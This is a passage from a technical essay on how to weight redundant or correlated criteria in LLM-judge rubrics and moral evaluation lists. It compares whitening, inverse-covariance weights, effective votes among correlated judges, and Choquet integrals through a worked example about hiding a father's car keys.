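Only the whitened weights allow for correlation. The full method scored 17.7 points higher than GPT-4o without criteria, and the same method with equal weights scored 14.4 points higher. Showing the model sample answers before it wrote criteria was enough for a gain of 11.2 points. Whitening added 3.3 points over equal weights, but only 0.9 points, or about three pairs, over weights from a language model.

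Other tests in the paper give better evidence for whitening. On a benchmark with 10,200 human preferences, whitened weights scored 73.7% and equal weights scored 71.2%. Whitened weights also came first on both benchmarks with a different judge, Llama 3.1-405B. In another test on JudgeBench, the team let the search continue until the filters had rejected 20 proposals. Accuracy with equal weights fell to 66.3%, while accuracy with whitened weights stayed at 73.1%. One would expect this if a longer search adds more correlated criteria and whitening offsets them.

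The quality of the list still mattered more than the weights. When all the sample answers came from GPT-4o and none from Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy with whitened weights fell to 62.3%. The JudgeBench ablations vary the source of the sample answers and the stopping point but keep the redundancy filter, so they don't measure how much the filter contributed.

### What whitened weights do to repeats

If the edges were known, the weights that minimise the bound would be Σ⁻¹μ, where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Estimating the edges takes labelled examples, which the team wanted to do without, so it set the weights in proportion to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where **1** is a list of ones. Multiplying the scores by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, makes them uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, which statisticians call whitening. With these weights, each whitened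 score counts equally in the total.

The proof fixes these weights only up to a common scale, so we can let an uncorrelated item have a weight of 1. Take *n* items with variance 1 and a correlation of *r* between every pair, and suppose they have no correlation with the rest of the list. Multiplying a list of *n* ones by their correlation matrix gives the same list times 1 + (n − 1)r. The inverse of the matrix therefore divides it by that number, and the inverse square root divides it by the number's square root. Adding up the *n* weights gives

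- whitened weights: n/√(1 + (n − 1)r)
- full inverse-covariance weights: n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

For three items with a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the whitened weights add up to 1.79 and the full inverse weights to 1.07. If the items are the three statements of the father's objection, the car-keys total is 1.18 − 1.79 × 0.72 = −0.11 with whitened weights and 1.18 − 1.07 × 0.72 = +0.41 with full inverse weights. The correct total is +0.46, so whitening removes more than half of the double counting but still gives the wrong verdict.

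A higher correlation would not solve this. As *r* approaches 1, the whitened total approaches √n rather than 1, so four near-perfect copies count as two items. In the car-keys case, whitening can compensate for one repeat of the objection but not two.

This is because the proof behind the weights assumes that the edges are interchangeable after whitening, so no whitened score is expected to be more informative than another. That assumption is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the criteria, but it doesn't fit repeated items. If three near-copies with pairwise correlations of 0.9 each have the same edge as an uncorrelated item, whitening reduces their edges to 0.60 while the uncorrelated item's edge stays at 1.

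Full inverse weights come closer to the right total here, but they are fragile. Suppose autonomy has a correlation of 0.9 with both the right to self-determination and the duty of respect, and only the correlation between the right and the duty changes:

| Correlation of right and duty | Weight of autonomy | Weight of the right | Weight of the duty | Car-keys total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
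| 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | +0.41 |
| 0.70 | −1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | +0.28 |
| 0.65 | −5.00 | 3.33 | 3.33 | −0.02 |

In the second and third rows, the father's autonomy counts in favour of hiding his keys. Lowering one correlation from 0.70 to 0.65 reverses the verdict, and that change is well within the error of many estimates.

Whitened weights are less extreme, but they also become harder to estimate as items become more alike. The error bound in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* grows with λ^(−3/2), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. For equally correlated items with variance 1, λ is 1 − *r*, so the bound grows 11-fold when *r* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and about 350-fold when *r* rises to 0.99. For exact copies, λ is zero and the matrix has no inverse.

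### Correlation across cases and overlap in content

A more basic problem with using these weights on a moral list is that a correlation needs more than one case. Recursive Rubric Decomposition can compare criteria by their scores on many answers, but Kaleido gives each item one score for one act. The same items could be scored on thousands of other situations, but the correlations would show which concerns tend to occur together, which is different from overlap in content.

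Suppose there are many buttons, some of which give Bill the first of his two vaccines, some the second, some both and some neither. Whether a button gives one vaccine may have no correlation with whether it gives the other. Correlation-based weights would then count both vaccines in full, although the second adds nothing once he has the first.

Discounting too much can also reverse a verdict. The risks to the father and to other road users often rise and fall together. Suppose their correlation is 0.8. Full inverse weights then divide their joint support by 1.8, which lowers it from 1.18 to 0.66. Even if the father's objection is counted only once, the total is 0.66 − 0.72 = −0.06. Collecting more cases would make the estimate of 0.8 more precise but would not correct the mistake.

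The bound was also derived for a different task, in which criteria are noisy estimates of which answer is better. Two estimates that share the same errors should get less weight than two that don't. The father's safety and other people's safety are separate considerations rather than estimates of one fact, so each can keep its full weight however often they occur together.

Whitening based on covariances rather than correlations gives an uncorrelated item a weight inversely proportional to how much its score varies. Relevance scores that are almost always near 1 would therefore get huge weights, even though much of their small variation may be noise. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, saw a related effect when they rescaled grading criteria so that meeting any one of them raised the score by the same average amount. Even though they used the true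 labels to rescale, the share of answer sets that one judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small average increase enlarges the noise.

### Effective votes

Correlation is a suitable tool for asking how much independent evidence several judges provide. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items in the main test, 100 people had already given their answers, and the majority answer counted as correct. The effective number of votes is

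k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. This is the same expression that limits the number of useful criteria in the error bound. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, it gives 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Using models from different developers didn't help much, since the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. The panel included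 GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the correlation might be different for newer models.

Kohli also tried weighting the judges by the inverse of their correlation matrix, using the correct answers to estimate it:

| Test | Majority vote | Inverse-correlation weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI (does a sentence follow?) | 72.0% | 72.4% |
| SNLI (the same task, other sentences) | 77.7% | 78.4% |
| AlphaNLI (which explanation fits?) | 88.7% | 86.2% |
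| RewardBench (which answer is better?) | 92.7% | 94.1% |

The weights helped on three tests and hurt on one, and Kohli left them out of the main comparison because they were unstable. If they are this unreliable for judges, even with 1,000 items and known answers to learn from, they are risky to use for moral considerations.

The effective number of votes could still be useful for interpreting agreement between roles. If a model mentions a concern in five roles, researchers could measure how much those roles tend to include and omit the same important concerns. If the overlap is high, they might count the five mentions as only two votes for the concern's importance.

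### Giving a weight to every set of items

Similarity and correlation are indirect ways to estimate the joint weight of several items. One can instead state the joint weight of each set of items directly, as the Choquet integral requires. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *Interacting criteria*, such methods often demand more from decision-makers.

The Choquet integral relies on a capacity, a function *w* that gives a weight to every set of items. It has to meet two conditions:

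- The empty set has weight 0.
- Adding an item never lowers the weight, so if A is part of B, then w(A) ≤ w(B).

Analysts usually also scale the capacity so that the full set has a weight of 1. A plain sum is the special case in which every set's weight equals the sum of its items' weights.

A capacity records only the joint weight, not the reason for it. Bert's and Ernie's benefits are separate, but because they are worth 10 each and 18 together, they look the same as benefits that partly overlap. A capacity also can't represent heat and rain as reasons against a run, because adding rain to heat lowered the weight from 6 to 4, and the second condition doesn't allow an added reason to lower the weight.

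Suppose the list for the car-keys case has three objections: autonomy, the right to self-determination, and independence. Each weighs 0.72 alone. The first two are identical. Independence is mostly the same concern again, but 0.18 of its weight comes from something new, that the father can get about without asking for lifts. The capacity, left on the original scale, is:

| Set | Joint weight |
| --- | --- |
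| Any one of the three | 0.72 |
| Autonomy and self-determination | 0.72 |
| Independence and either of the others | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.90 |

If all three apply fully, the total for hiding the keys is 1.18 − 0.90 = +0.28.

The Choquet integral extends this to items that apply to different degrees. Let the scores range from 0 to 1, put them in order from lowest to highest as x₁ to xₙ, and set x₀ to 0. Then

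C = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) × w(Aᵢ)

where Aᵢ is the set of items from the *i*-th position upwards. The formula cuts the scores into horizontal layers and multiplies the thickness of each layer by the joint weight of all the items that reach it. For example, say that autonomy and self-determination have scores of 0.5 and independence has a score of 1. All three reach the first layer, which contributes 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. Only independence reaches the second, which contributes 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36. The objection therefore weighs 0.81, compared with 1.44 in a weighted sum.

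When exact repeats have equal weights but different scores, the Choquet integral uses the highest score. Noisy scores therefore push its result slightly upward, just as they do when repeats are merged by keeping the highest score.

### Scores for and against

The formula above only covers scores of zero or more, but moral lists have items both for and against. Its two standard extensions to negative scores treat overlap very differently.

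The symmetric extension computes the supporting and opposing sides separately and subtracts one result from the other. Overlap then reduces the weight of each side in the same way. Each side can also have its own capacity, which makes sense if items overlap differently on the two sides.

The asymmetric extension puts all the scores, including negative ones, into a single ordered list and applies one capacity to it. Suppose autonomy and self-determination are identical, so that either or both have a weight of 1. If both have a score of −0.72, the result is −0.72, as it should be. But if autonomy has a score of −0.72 and self-determination has a score of 0, the formula gives

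−0.72 × 1 + (0 − (−0.72)) × 1 = 0

so the objection disappears. The asymmetric version effectively requires both statements of the objection before it counts either of them. The symmetric version gives −0.72 in both cases, which makes it the better choice for repeats.

### Why subtracting pairs is not enough

A tempting shortcut is to measure the overlap of every pair and subtract it from the sum. For the three objections, autonomy and self-determination share 0.72, and each of them shares 0.54 with independence. The calculation is

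0.72 + 0.72 + 0.72 − 0.72 − 0.54 − 0.54 = 0.36

The three objections together now weigh half as much as any one of them. All three share the same 0.54, which the first three terms count three times and the pairwise terms remove three times. It has to go back in once:

0.36 + 0.54 = 0.90

This last term is the three-way overlap in the inclusion-exclusion formula. Leaving it out overstates the case for hiding the keys, giving a total of +0.82 instead of +0.28. If the support were only 0.60, the omission would reverse the verdict by changing the total from −0.30 to +0.24.

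The error grows quickly when the items are exact copies. Three copies have a combined weight of 3 and three pairwise overlaps of 1 each, so subtracting the overlaps leaves 0. Four copies have six pairwise overlaps, which gives 4 − 6 = −2, so an objection stated four times counts in favor of the act. A method that corrects overlap in pairs can therefore do worse than one that ignores it.

### The cost of a capacity

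With *n* items, a capacity has 2ⁿ − 2 free values, since the empty set and the full set have fixed weights. That is 30 for five items and 254 for eight. Nobody could judge 254 sets of moral considerations carefully, and the judgments would also have to meet the condition that adding an item never lowers the weight. If the eight items are split evenly between two sides and each side is treated separately, the number falls to 29, with 14 values for each side and one for the relative weight of the sides.

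Limiting the order of interaction also saves effort. A capacity of order two, for example, has a weight for each item and an adjustment for each pair, but no adjustments for larger groups. Eight items then need 35 free values instead of 254. Such a capacity can handle lists in which no three items share a concern, but it can't represent three statements of one objection.

The condition on adding items prevents the absurd results of plain subtraction, but it also limits the correction. Each item must still add at least zero when all the others are present, so its overlaps with them can't add up to more than its own weight. Adding this up over all the items counts every overlap twice. Pairwise adjustments can therefore remove at most half of the sum, and *n* copies of an item with weight 1 still weigh at least n/2:

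| Copies | Plain sum | Whitened weights, *r* near 1 | Pairwise subtraction | Lowest possible with a capacity of order two | Full capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |

In the car-keys case, a capacity of order two could give a total of +0.10 for three copies of the objection, which is the right verdict by a small margin. With four copies, the total would be −0.26 at best, so the verdict would be wrong.

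A single verdict needs only a small part of a full capacity, because the Choquet integral uses only nested sets: the highest-scoring item, the top two, the top three, and so on. Eight items on one side therefore need at most eight joint weights. The son could rank the objections by score and say how much each one adds to those above it. Asking the same question corrected the swing weights, and here his answers would account for overlaps among any number of items without separate calculations. They would apply only to lists with that order, though, so a system that judged thousands of acts would need new answers for each new order.

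For a capacity that works across many cases, one can break the items into their underlying parts. In the example with independence, there are three:

| Part | Weight | Autonomy | Self-determination | Independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared by all three | 0.54 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared by the first two only | 0.18 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Getting about without lifts | 0.18 | No | No | Yes |

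The joint weight of any set of items is the total weight of the parts that at least one of them contains. Three weights and a yes-or-no table of which items contain which parts therefore determine every value in the capacity, including the three-way overlap. But someone who can name and weigh the parts could also score them directly and add the results. The parts would then be the non-redundant criteria that decision analysts ask for, and the original items would be kept as explanations.
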